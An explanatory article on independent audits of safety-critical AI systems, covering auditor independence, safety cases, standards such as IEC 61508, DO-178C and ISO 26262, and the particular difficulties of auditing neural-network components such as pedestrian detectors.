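# Independent Audit of Safety-Critical AI Systems

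## Safety-critical AI, audits and independence

In an independent audit of a safety-critical AI system, an assessor (a person or body with no stake in the result) systematically examines the system, the evidence for its safety and the way its maker works. A system is safety-critical if its malfunction could kill or injure people; some definitions add damage to property or the environment. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) lists anti-lock brakes, ventilators, train control, reactor shutdown systems and diagnostic imaging as examples.

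Software has run safety-critical systems for decades. Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions written by an engineer, are newer. In a driving system, the learned component is usually a neural network that identifies objects, such as pedestrians and lamp posts, from camera, radar or laser data. Other software then uses those labels to steer or brake. A wrong label can affect the brakes within a fraction of a second, without a person checking it first.

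Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sepsis alarm affects patients through the staff who respond to it. Its learned component turns a patient's vital signs and laboratory results into a risk score, and when the score crosses a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert and decides what to do. An alarm that fails to sound may delay antibiotics, and frequent false alerts may lead staff to ignore true ones.

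Flight-control software turns the pilot's commands into movements of the aircraft's control surfaces. Engineers write it to an explicit specification, and a learned component is more likely to be outside it, for instance in a camera system that finds the runway and passes the runway's position to conventional code. Some industrial rules exclude AI altogether. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text for Norwegian engineering students, explains that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, does not permit AI, partly because nobody can review a trained network's code as they would a conventional program's.

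The National Academies committee calls a system safe when its risk, a function of how often harm occurs and how bad it is, falls below what society will tolerate. No safety-critical AI system is safe in an absolute sense. For commercial jets in 2022, the fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day could expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. A judgement that a system is safe applies only to the operating conditions for which its maker declares it safe, such as particular roads, weather or patients.

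### Testing, verification, audit and certification

People often use these four words interchangeably. To test an automatic emergency brake, for example, engineers drive the car at a dummy pedestrian and record whether it stops.

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) defines verification as showing, for each phase of development, that its output meets the objectives set for that phase. If the specification calls for detection at 60 metres in rain, verifiers show by analysis or tests that the design achieves this. Checking whether 60 metres was the right figure is a separate task, which engineers call validation.

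The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the British standard for military equipment, defines an audit as a check on whether safety work followed the plan, whether the plan could achieve its aims and whether people carried it out effectively. An auditor may run no tests at all. Lundteigen describes a typical assessment of the safety electronics in a process plant, in which one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site interviewing staff and spot-checking the main documents. A company can pass a process audit, which examines only how it works and documents its work, even if its product is dangerous.

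Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product or process meets a named standard. For example, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified an industrial safety controller made by ABB, and the certificate covers both the controller's reliability and the working procedures in its manual. Such certificates depend on an assessor's review, which relies on the maker's verification and testing records, so a gap in the test records can go unnoticed during both review and certification.

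*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine how the parts of AI systems work together, set three conditions for calling something an "audit": an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard, and examination of risks at the level of the whole system. Most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor and resembled evaluations more than audits. Many used ready-made tools for checking single components.

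### Degrees of independence

Auditors can be independent in different ways, as well as to different degrees. *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies review of the Space Shuttle's software from the early 1990s, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. A technically independent team takes no part in the development, forms its own view of the problem and uses its own tools where it can. Managerial independence means the team chooses what to examine and how, and answers to an organisation outside the project. Financial independence means somebody outside the project controls the team's budget. The US Navy's Trident submarine programme had all three, with one naval laboratory writing the software and a separate one checking it.

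Most checkers have less independence. The checker closest to the developer is another engineer on the same team. This arrangement is fast, but the National Academies reviewers thought it could barely count as independent, because the checker answers to the same managers, uses the same checklists and may approve a faulty group decision without noticing the fault.

An audit department separate from the developers has different managers, which reduces some of the pressure on its auditors. They are still under pressure from the company's profits and deadlines, and because they share the company's habits, they tend to overlook what the developers overlooked. A department that appears independent on the organisation chart can also depend financially on the programme it oversees. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director and not to the Shuttle programme,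 but part of its funds came from that programme. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), the public and other external parties do not regard internal audits of AI as credible or independent.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) classifies most third-party audits of algorithms as work by an outside firm that the developer pays. Such a firm has its own managers and reputation to protect, but it also wants the next contract. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites earlier research on "external" assessments in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. Proposed remedies include pooled funding, rotating assessors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

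A public authority does not depend on the developer for business, and the law may give it a right of access. But politics and budgets can influence it, and it may lack specialists and so rely on the developer's own account of the system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper about the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) advise against relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and speed.

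Researchers with no tie to a company have no obligation to it, but they usually see only what it publishes or sells. Brundage and colleagues observe that most third-party assessments of AI have this limitation. Public material rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. Outside researchers also face pressure from companies, which may threaten to sue them, and Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for research done in good faith. Academic careers add another pressure by rewarding striking results over dull ones.

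Auditors who are more distant from the developer have more freedom but tend to know less about the system, so greater independence does not always make an audit better. The US Air Force also told the Shuttle reviewers that the farther a checking team was from the development team, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could act on them.

Safety standards use a grade called the integrity level to match the assessor's required independence to the possible harm. In the version that Sammarco and Fries adapted from IEC 61508 for mining machinery, an independent person is enough where a failure could cause only minor injury, and a third party should assess systems whose failure could threaten life. Their definition of "third party" includes a division or subsidiary of the same company, provided that its management and resources are separate. A reader who sees "third-party assessment"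 on a certificate may therefore assume more independence than the definition requires.

Ghanem and Al-Bander would replace the yes-or-no label with grades. On their scale for who controls the auditor, 0 means self-review and 3 means that someone other than the developer appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access. They designed the scale for AI agents and added two more, one for whether the assessor's AI tools share components with the system under audit and one for whether anyone could have altered the evidence undetected. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so a publicly appointed auditor who relies on logs that the developer could edit gets a 1. This is severe, but it helps address a problem that payment rules miss, which is that an honest developer and an honest assessor can overlook the same error for the same reason.

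### The safety case

In much of safety engineering, the assessor examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and other industries followed. Developers are supposed to start the case with the first design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Under the Ministry of Defence's guidance, *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the case should include, at a minimum, evidence that the system meets its safety requirements, that those requirements were the right ones, and that the people in key roles were competent.

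A very small safety case for a sepsis alarm might run:

- Claim: on this hospital's adult wards, the alarm does not make treatment for sepsis any later than it was before.
- Argument: nurses still make all the checks they made before the alarm came, so when it misses a case they find the case as early as they used to.
- Evidence: ward records for the six months before and after installation show as many checks per patient, and no longer wait for antibiotics.

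The middle line is the one an assessor can examine, because it states an assumption that the other two leave unstated, that nurses will not relax once a machine is monitoring. The assessor can test this by asking about night shifts. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published safety case for a general-purpose AI system for lacking such a line. It attached evidence directly to the claim that the system posed no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument to connect the two. The British defence standard uses the term "counter-evidence" for material that could refute a safety claim. A developer who needs approval has little incentive to look for it, which is a good reason to have someone else do so.

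Safety cases can become documents that only confirm a decision already made, which engineers call paper safety. Some have failed in this way before fatal accidents.

### Two ways an audit could help

An audit may show others, such as buyers, regulators, insurers and passengers, how safe a system is. It may also make the developer more careful, because somebody competent will check the work. The US Air Force reported both effects to the National Academies reviewers. It said independent checkers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and it believed that "the mere presence of a capable IV&V team" (independent verification and validation, the American term for this kind of checking) gave developers a significant incentive to do good work. NASA had a similar experience with the Shuttle and the International Space Station, where new analysts with new tools found problems well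 into operations, after the agency's best engineers had worked on both. These reports are weak evidence on the size of either effect, because they are the impressions of organisations that buy and run such checks and had no comparable unaudited projects for comparison.

An audit can inform the public or make developers more careful, and either effect can occur without the other. A confidential audit might scare a developer into better habits but give passengers no information. A published report might be accurate but come too late to change the finished product. The two effects also require different evidence. Audits are informative if systems that passed go on to hurt fewer people than systems that did badly. Showing that audits induce care would require comparing developers who expected an audit with similar developers who did not. A low crash rate among audited cars does not establish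 either effect, since careful companies may be the ones that volunteer.

### The proposal of Falco and colleagues

In July 2021, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues proposed the best-known general scheme for auditing AI, the Independent Audit of AI Systems, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. The twenty authors included NASA engineers, a specialist from the reinsurer Swiss Re and a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. They intended the scheme mainly for widely used life-critical systems and based it on three principles.

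Under the first principle, a developer assesses a system's risks before it goes into use, lists them and says how it will reduce each one. For systems that learn, the assessment continues afterwards, since its assumptions can go out of date as conditions change. The second principle is an audit trail, like an aircraft's flight recorder. A medical device would log every keypress with the time and the sensor readings. Falco and colleagues wanted the law to require that anonymous data on accidents and near misses be made public, which goes further than aviation, where disclosure of individual incident reports is voluntary. They also noted that a recorder is of little use without trained investigators to interpret its data. The third principle is adherence to local rules. A robot in an assisted-living home may have to meet both a city's privacy requirements and a health regulator's rules. National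 boards for each industry would settle doubtful cases, and insurers, courts and government agencies would supply the pressure to comply.

The proposed model for auditing AI is financial auditing. The authors recount that American accounting principles took effect in 1973 and that the Securities and Exchange Commission made listed companies adopt them in under 18 months. Investors have since trusted audited accounts, except in cases of fraud such as Enron's. AI auditors would likewise follow a shared set of rules. Experts and affected groups would turn existing laws and good practice into "implementable, measurable, binary (compliant/non-compliant) audit rules".

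The analogy with financial auditing is useful but limited. Accounting rules largely define what a correct set of accounts is, so an auditor who checks accounts against those rules has checked most of what matters. No rulebook defines which situations will confuse a driving system. Falco and colleagues acknowledge much of this, writing that the range of situations a highly automated system may meet is often poorly defined and that formal proof has to give way to methods such as stress tests. They report no trial of the scheme and say it would need testing and refinement on working systems.

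With a binary rule, two assessors should reach the same answer, a developer cannot easily negotiate over it, and an insurer can write the rule into a policy. Binary rules suit questions of fact, such as whether the recorder works, whether somebody reviewed the last software change, and whether the list of hazards is current. They are much less suited to the final verdict, because a rule can cover only a hazard that somebody has already thought of. A company could satisfy every rule while its cars failed to recognise a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

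Older practice leaves the assessor more room for judgement. Under the mining guidance of Sammarco and Fries, an assessment ends in acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, and for each shortcoming the assessor must say whether the evidence is missing, insufficient or of the wrong kind. Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety cases into fixed standards, because the method depends on an argument made for one system in one setting. But a fluent writer can use a flexible argument to make a poor system look good. Auditors could sensibly apply pass/fail rules to records and procedures, and give a reasoned, qualified judgement on the claim that the system is safe. They should also state the limits of that judgement. Brundage and colleagues would have every audit finding list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails, so a finding about a driving system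 would expire if the maker replaced the software or sent the cars to a city with snow.

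## How these audits differ from audits of ordinary software

### An ordinary software audit

A company that sells payroll software or online storage often has a SOC 2 report, an ISO 27001 certificate or both to show its customers. For SOC 2, an American scheme, an accounting firm examines the company's controls, the routines and safeguards that protect customers' data. ISO 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. A certification body audits the company against it, makes a shorter visit each year and repeats the full audit every three years. In both schemes the company pays its auditor.

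Suppose the company promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. The auditor gets a list of everyone who left in the past year, picks perhaps 25 names and checks when each account closed. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the auditor records two exceptions, the company explains what went wrong, and the overall opinion can still be favourable. Sampling suits this question because the auditor wants to know whether a routine generally works, and a single lapse is rarely a disaster.

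Many of these audits cover only security, so the auditor does not check whether the software's results are correct. A payroll program could underpay everyone with a double-barrelled surname and still pass, as long as programmers had reviewed and logged each change as promised. Developers routinely release such software with known faults and fix the worst ones in later updates, which makes sense when they can restore lost data or refund the money. ISO 27001 requires a risk assessment, but it concerns risks to information, and neither scheme requires anyone to assess how a fault could physically injure people.

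Much of the paperwork used in safety engineering would be familiar to a SOC 2 auditor. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, DO-178B, the 1992 edition of aviation's software guidelines, required developers to have plans for development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. They also needed written standards for requirements, design and code, and a system for tracking problems.

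### An audit of life-critical software, step by step

An emergency shutdown system for a chemical reactor is a simple example of a safety system without AI. A sensor measures the pressure, a programmable controller compares it with a limit, and a valve cuts off the feed if the pressure is too high. Assessors would examine this system under IEC 61508 or under IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants. In these standards, "audit" means only a process audit. The wider judgement of whether the system will reliably reduce the risk as much as it should is called a "functional safety assessment". According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from a British industry group, many people confuse the two, and a project needs both.

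The work starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways the reactor could hurt people, such as a runaway reaction that bursts the vessel, along with the causes and likely consequences of each. The assessor mainly checks the list for omissions. In the experience of the 61508 Association, the most serious failings tend to be in areas that nobody addressed, so the assessor needs to know the kind of plant well enough to notice what is missing.

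Next, the engineers work out the integrity level. IEC 61508 does not prescribe one for any particular application, as Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change* explains, so the company derives it from its own analysis. Suppose the pressure runs out of control once in ten years, and the company will accept a burst vessel at most once in 5,000 years. If nothing else would prevent the burst, the shutdown may fail at most once in every 500 times the plant needs it. That requirement falls in safety integrity level (SIL) 2, which covers failure rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000. Each level is ten times stricter than the one below, up to SIL 4.

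Engineers can easily get this arithmetic wrong in a way that makes their own requirements looser. Had they guessed that the pressure runs away once in 100 years, the shutdown would be allowed to fail one time in 50, and SIL 1 would be enough. Every later requirement would also be less strict, including those for choosing the assessor. The assessor therefore has to question the inputs as well as the calculation.

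The engineers then write the safety requirements. A requirement such as "shut down the reactor on high pressure" must also specify the pressure, the time allowed and what happens if the sensor fails. According to the 61508 Association, assessors commonly find the requirements document incomplete, with gaps on how fast the system must respond or how often the plant will need it. Citing Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the association also reports that specification errors caused almost half of past serious incidents. Testing the software against its specification is a poor way to catch such errors, because the software may be doing exactly what the specification requires.

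Tracing comes next, and it is the most visible difference between safety work and ordinary software practice. The assessor picks a hazard and follows it through the requirement, the design and the code to a test result, then tries the same route in reverse. Lundteigen traces the requirement to shut down on high pressure through the design of a shutdown system like this one. The requirement leads to a particular controller, then to pressure transmitter PT-101, wired to a particular channel of an input card, and to valve XV-101 on an output card. A hazard with no requirement is a gap, and so is a requirement with no test. Code that doesn't trace back to a requirement is also a problem, because nobody has considered what it might do.

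*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes a rule that takes tracing further for the most critical flight software. Engineers must write their tests from the requirements and then measure how thoroughly those tests exercise the branches of the code. If the tests miss a branch, the engineers may have forgotten a test, written too vague a requirement, or left in code that serves no purpose. A neural network has no such correspondence between requirements and lines of code, which is one reason assessors need other methods for learned components.

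The assessor also watches some tests. For the reactor, engineers might feed a rising false signal into PT-101 and time how long XV-101 takes to close, first at the factory and again after installation. An assessor who is present can see whether the test set-up matches the real plant, and whether the team repeated a failed run until it passed without reporting the failures. Lundteigen's sample checklist includes other questions, such as whether the valve stays closed until a person resets the system, and whether backup sensors run through separate cards so that one broken card cannot disable them all.

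At the end of a stage, the assessor can accept the work in full, accept it with qualifications or reject it, according to *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*, an article by Nunns, a specialist at ABB. A qualified acceptance means that evidence is missing and the team must supply it by a date agreed with the assessor. A rejection means that there is serious doubt about safety, and the team must do urgent work and be assessed again. Nunns adds that many qualifications arise because clients never formally reviewed and approved key documents, or because nobody can trace a safety function from its specification to its final test. Some of these findings have no material effect on safety, so assessors of life-critical software can also spend a good deal of time on paperwork.

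The assessment must be complete "before hazards are introduced", which for the reactor means before any chemicals go in. The 61508 Association complains that operators often plan a single assessment just before start-up, when findings come too late to prevent wasted work. By then the plant is ready and every day of delay costs money. Nunns warns that assessors can get drawn into arguments about cost and schedule, and wants a code of conduct that lets them give advice only if it cannot compromise their independence. The association leans more towards collaboration and suggests a less critical approach if the team becomes defensive. That may well encourage the team to share more evidence, but it also makes it harder for assessors to tell them on the last day that the plant cannot start.

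If the company later raises the pressure limit or replaces the controller, the engineers trace which requirements and tests the change affects, repeat those tests and have the change assessed before it takes effect. The National Academies committee notes that most safety standards and regulations require testing and recertification after changes. The system is also reassessed periodically even if nothing has changed, and Lundteigen gives five years as a typical interval. Between reassessments, engineers recalculate the failure rate from the faults that have occurred. If the rate is higher than the integrity level allows, they may replace equipment or test it more often.

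All this makes frequent updates laborious, though perhaps less so than developers fear. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) compared two flight-software projects, one developed in a single long sequence and the other in short cycles. The short-cycle project took 76% less total effort per requirement but more effort on verification, because the team kept rewriting code and repeating checks. With only one project of each kind, differences between the teams or the software could account for much of the 76%.

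### Stricter rules where more people could die

IEC 61508 sets both the engineering methods and the assessor's independence by safety integrity level (SIL). Lundteigen reproduces some of the standard's tables of methods, which require developers to document every development step at all four levels, with low effort at SIL 1 and high effort at SIL 4. The standard makes no recommendation about automated checks of error-prone parts of a programming language at SIL 1 and 2, but strongly recommends them at SIL 3 and 4. A company that ignores a strong recommendation must justify its decision.

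The rules on independence, as Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* summarises them, are:

| Integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

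At SIL 2 and 3, the choice between the minimum and the preferred assessor depends on the organisation and other factors. Nunns notes that IEC 61508 sometimes bases the assessor's required independence on the possible consequences of a failure rather than the SIL. He adds that IEC 61511, for process plants, is more relaxed and considers neither. A company can therefore face looser rules on its assessor if it picks IEC 61511.

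Even an "independent organisation" may not have to be a separate company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, which reproduces IEC guidance, explains that a company may be able to use its own staff at this level if their management and resources are separate from the developers'. Similarly, under Sammarco and Fries's mining guidance, a subsidiary could count as a third party. Allowing this makes some sense where few outsiders know the technology.

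Aviation's current guidelines, DO-178C, date from 2011 and grade software by the worst thing its failure could do to an aircraft. For each level they set objectives that the developer must show are met, such as consistent requirements or tests that cover the code. The table takes its harm categories and totals from *Beyond Tradition* (Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar, 2023) and its examples from the International Federation of Airworthiness. Its counts of objectives that need independence come from Rapita Systems, a company that sells testing tools, and other published counts of these differ by a few objectives.

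| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Example | Objectives | Needing independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many deaths, loss of the aircraft | Flight controls, autopilot | 71 | 33 |
| B | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | Brakes | 69 | 21 |
| C | Discomfort, possible injuries, heavier crew workload | Flight management system | 62 | 8 |
| D | Slight discomfort or extra work | Maintenance data recorder | 26 | 5 |
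| E | None | In-flight entertainment | 0 | 0 |

The steps between levels are uneven. Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but twelve more of its objectives require independence, so the extra strictness is mostly in who does the checking. The amount of work drops most between levels C and D, where the number of verification objectives falls from 34 to nine.

Under DO-178C, a colleague of the developer can usually do an independent check. LDRA's *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from another toolmaker, summarises the official explanation: someone other than the developer must do the check, but they can have the same employer and reporting line, and a suitably approved software tool can sometimes replace them. The person who wrote the code may also write the tests of the broader requirements, but someone else must write the most detailed tests.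 The aim is to stop one engineer's misreading of a requirement from entering both the code and its test, which a colleague can often do.

The authorities add another layer of oversight, although this too depends partly on company employees. Rushby explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves engineers inside aircraft companies to do much of its oversight, including reviews at set stages of development. These engineers know the system better than a visitor would, and there are more of them than the FAA could supply itself, but they are paid by the company whose work they review.

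The levels are based on target failure rates. The usual target for a failure that could destroy an aircraft is one in a billion flight hours, and Rushby derives it simply. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten potentially catastrophic failures each, there are 100 ways to lose it. Multiplying ten million hours by 100 gives a billion, so each kind of failure must happen less than once in a billion hours if none is to be expected in the life of the fleet.

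Rushby points out that the targets are failure rates, but the objectives concern whether the software is correct, and developers of more dangerous software just have to meet more of them. The guidelines do not explain why meeting 71 objectives instead of 69 should make the failure rate a hundred times lower. Testing cannot easily settle the matter either, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years.

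Learned components can meet some of these objectives. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, a 2022 paper on level D software, shows that a developer can satisfy the limited set that applies at that level. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) applies level C to a network that reads the signs beside a runway. Of the 23 objectives analysed, the developers met 14 directly and covered four by testing the network model in place of the executable code. They justified the last five through the design of the surrounding system, which limits the harm a wrong answer can do. The analysis left out objectives that a network does not make harder, such as those on planning. These results are encouraging for minor functions, but they do not show that a network could run the flight controls, where developers would have to meet many more requirements for independent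 checks and could rely less on other parts of the aircraft to contain a mistake.

Carmakers use ISO 26262, which grades hazards from A to D. The grade depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how hard it would be for the driver or others to avoid the harm. Steering that could lock at motorway speed would score high on all three and get a D.

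The standard has three kinds of "confirmation measure". In a confirmation review, somebody checks whether a key document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, is good enough. A functional safety audit is a process audit. In a functional safety assessment, an assessor judges whether the whole system is safe with respect to faults in its electronics. For the assessment, the standard requires nothing at grade A. At B, it recommends an assessor other than the original engineer. At C, the assessor must come from a different team with a different immediate boss. At D, the assessor must be independent of the responsible department in management, resources and authority to release the product. The review of the hazard analysis needs this highest degree of independence at every grade, which is sensible because the hazard analysis determines the grade.

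All of these people may work for the carmaker. An engineer can satisfy the independence rules of ISO 26262 or DO-178C, and possibly even those of IEC 61508, without any outside firm examining the system. Whether an outsider must also approve it depends on the law.

### The two kinds of audit side by side

| | Ordinary software audit | Audit of life-critical software |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Does the company follow its own controls for protecting data? | Is the system safe enough for this use in these conditions? |
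| Time of entry | Once the controls are in place, often looking back over several months | Ideally from the hazard analysis, and always before anyone is at risk |
| Access | Policies, interviews, samples of logs and records | Hazard analysis, requirements, design, code, test records and live tests |
| Burden of proof | The auditor reports exceptions found in a sample | The developer must have evidence for every safety requirement, and a gap counts against release |
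| Rare failures | Acceptable if the routine generally works | Engineers analyse them even if they have never happened |
| Updates | The developer releases them freely, and the auditor later samples the change records | The developer traces the effects, repeats tests and may need fresh approval first |
| Consequence of a finding | A note in the report, perhaps a lost certificate or customer | A fix by an agreed date, limits on use, or no release |

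The right-hand column describes good practice, and real audits often fall short of it. The National Academies committee observes that the FAA usually gets involved early in the development of a safety system, while the US road-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. In lower-risk sectors, a demonstration or a testimonial may be the only evidence anyone asks for. Safety assessors also use samples because nobody has time to read everything, but in a safety audit the developer is supposed to hold a complete set of evidence, so the assessor should be able to trace any sampled item to related evidence.

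Suppose a company trains a neural network to find people in pictures. It first uses the network to sort holiday photographs and later sells it to a maker of driverless cars. The network misses one person in 1,000, a figure invented for this example.

An auditor of the photo service would ask who can see the pictures, whether the company encrypts them and how quickly former employees lose access. The auditor might never look at the network. If the network fails to label a grandmother in a photo, her family can add the label by hand, and the company can improve the network next month. Finding that three former employees can still open customers' albums would be much more serious than finding a thousand missing labels.

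For the car, the audit would start from the hazard that it does not brake for a pedestrian. How strict the audit must be depends on whether anything besides the network could prevent the collision. A driver who is watching the road might brake in time, but a driverless car has nobody to do so and should therefore have a higher integrity level. The company would then need to specify how far away the car must detect people, including children and people in wheelchairs, in the dark and in the rain.

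The figure of one in 1,000 is now of little use to the assessor, because the misses could be scattered at random or the network could miss almost everyone who wears a long dark coat at night. The National Academies committee warns that learned components tend to make more mistakes on unusual cases than on common ones. They can also learn the wrong cue. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A pedestrian detector might rely on the pavement, and then fail when someone crosses in the middle of the road. Holiday photographs would not reveal this. The committee recommends that a separate team decide what data the tests need and collect it, so that the gaps in the training pictures do not reappear in the test pictures.

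The assessor would also examine what the car does when the network's output is uncertain or wrong. The car could slow down to get a better view of an unidentified object, as the committee suggests, and a radar might detect a person the camera missed. A network that misses one person in 1,000 could be acceptable in a car where other equipment detects nearly all the people it misses, but unacceptable where heavy rain blinds both the camera and the radar.

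Retraining the network on more pictures of snow might make it worse at recognising cyclists. In the photo service, customers would discover this after the update. The carmaker would have to repeat the pedestrian and cyclist tests before sending the new version to any car. If the tests showed a weakness at night, the carmaker could hold back the release or declare the car safe for daylight only, a restriction that would make little sense for a photo service.

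ISO 26262 would cover only part of this audit, because it deals with faults, such as a broken camera or a programming error. A network that runs exactly as designed and still misses a pedestrian has no fault in this sense, so carmakers use a companion standard, ISO 21448, for such cases.

### Standards as evidence

A strict standard is mainly good evidence of what experienced people agreed to require, so complying with it does not prove that a system is safe. Whether the requirements reduce deaths is a separate question, and the answer is not entirely clear even in aviation, which has an excellent safety record.

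In *Explicate '78*, a NASA project for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to reconstruct the argument, unstated in DO-178C, for why meeting its objectives should make software safe enough. They found that the guidelines only aim to show that software meets its requirements. Meeting the requirements amounts to safety only if a separate process has already put everything necessary for safety into them and assigned the software the right level. A developer can follow the guidelines faithfully and still correctly implement bad requirements, and software given level D when it should have had level A will get far too little scrutiny.

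They also had trouble finding reasons for individual objectives. The experts who wrote DO-178C generally agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but they often disagreed about why, and even more about which objectives belonged at which level. Holloway and Graydon think this may help explain why companies report that different assessors demand such different things. The experts' agreement still has value, since people can learn from long experience that something works before they can explain it. But without shared reasons, the standard is hard to adapt to a new technology. Rushby gives the example of a developer who wants to replace a required test with a new method. The developer must show that the new method serves the same purpose as the test, but nobody has written that purpose down.

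The best evidence that the guidelines work is the safety record. In 2011, Rushby wrote that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. He concluded that the approach seemed effective but suggested several causes besides the guidelines. Investigators examine every accident, and the industry learns from their reports. New aircraft resemble old ones, and major changes come 10 or 20 years apart. A few experienced companies build the systems, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus work closely with their suppliers. Any of these could account for much of the record, and no comparable group of airliners flew without the guidelines. Rushby also wrote before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

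Comparing the levels would not help much, because autopilots and maintenance recorders do different jobs and fail in different ways. A better test would compare similar systems built under stricter and looser rules, but nobody is likely to run it because it could put passengers at risk.

The aviation record is therefore moderate evidence that strict standards help when careful companies apply them to a technology that changes slowly. It is much weaker evidence about driverless cars or medical AI, where developers may retrain a system every few months and many companies are new to safety work. Rushby already doubted that a single set of rules would suit medical devices, because they vary much more than aircraft do.

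## Auditing a component learned from data

### Where the usual audit trail breaks

An assessor can trace a requirement for a reactor's shutdown system to the lines of code that compare the pressure with its limit. This method fails for a car's pedestrian detector. Suppose the requirement is to detect a person at 60 metres. The developer collects many thousands of pictures with a box drawn around each pedestrian. A training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs, until the network's output comes close to the boxes. None of the millions of resulting weights stands for pedestrians or for 60 metres. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that people cannot interpret these numbers, so an assessor has little to trace the requirement to.

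The developer could not have written the missing rule by hand either. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of values in a single frame of high-definition video at about 6.2 million, and nobody knows how to write down which combinations of them represent a person. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic gap" for this lack of a specification linking inputs to outputs. According to the National Academies committee, the training examples take the specification's place. They are always an incomplete specification, because nobody can photograph every possible scene, so safety depends on the network responding sensibly to scenes that fall between the examples.

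Code coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests run, also stops being useful. A typical neural network has no separate branch for night or for children. It puts every picture through the same series of multiplications and additions, so even a photograph of an empty road runs every part of it to some degree. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test case can achieve 100% coverage.

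The third difficulty is that a learned component can cause an accident while every part of the system works as designed. Paterson and colleagues describe a car on a motorway that correctly reads a sign meant only for traffic leaving at the next junction. If the car places the sign on the main carriageway, it may stop abruptly in front of the vehicles behind it, even though its camera, wiring and code are all in order. Engineers therefore have to extend traditional hazard analysis, which covers parts that fail, to include parts that work but give the wrong answer.

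### What the assessor examines instead

The assessor first examines the declared operating conditions, because every later figure depends on them. A speed limit, a list of lighting conditions and a maximum rainfall can be compared with the data, but "urban roads in normal weather" is too vague to check. The assessor also needs to know how the car will detect that it has left these conditions. The National Academies committee warns that if another learned component uses the camera to detect fog, it will sometimes be wrong too. To train such a monitor, the developer needs examples of all the ways conditions can go out of bounds, and must accept some false alarms to catch nearly all the real departures.

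The assessor next checks where the data came from. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for companies seeking approval for learned components, which lists errors to look for. The developer may have used a different camera from the one on the finished product, or collected all the data from a single source. Staff may also have introduced errors while cleaning the data. For example, a script that deletes blurred pictures could delete most of those taken in rain. EASA expects developers to be able to trace each data set to its source and reproduce every processing step, so an assessor could rerun that script and see what it deleted.

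Labels need a separate check, in which an assessor can have someone redraw the boxes on a few hundred pictures without seeing the original ones. If the original labellers overlooked people half hidden behind parked cars, the network will have learned to overlook them too. If the same labellers also labelled the test pictures, the test will score those misses as correct, and further testing on those pictures would not reveal the problem.

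Developers normally divide their data into three sets. They train the network on one, use a second to compare versions and adjust settings, and keep the third for the final test. Machine learning engineers call the second set "validation data", which is unrelated to validation in the safety sense of checking that a requirement was the right one. EASA wants no data point in the test set to appear in either of the others. This rule is necessary but not enough, because two video frames a tenth of a second apart are different data points but almost the same picture. If the developer shuffles the frames and splits them at random, the test set will contain near-copies of the training pictures. It is safer to split by journey or by town.

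A fixed public test has a similar weakness. Locherer and colleagues give the example of a test catalogue in which a sensor must detect a black cylinder. Passing is some evidence of a conventional sensor's abilities, but a network can pass by learning just the cylinder. They suggest that the certifying body could create its own data, representative of real use and unknown to the developer.

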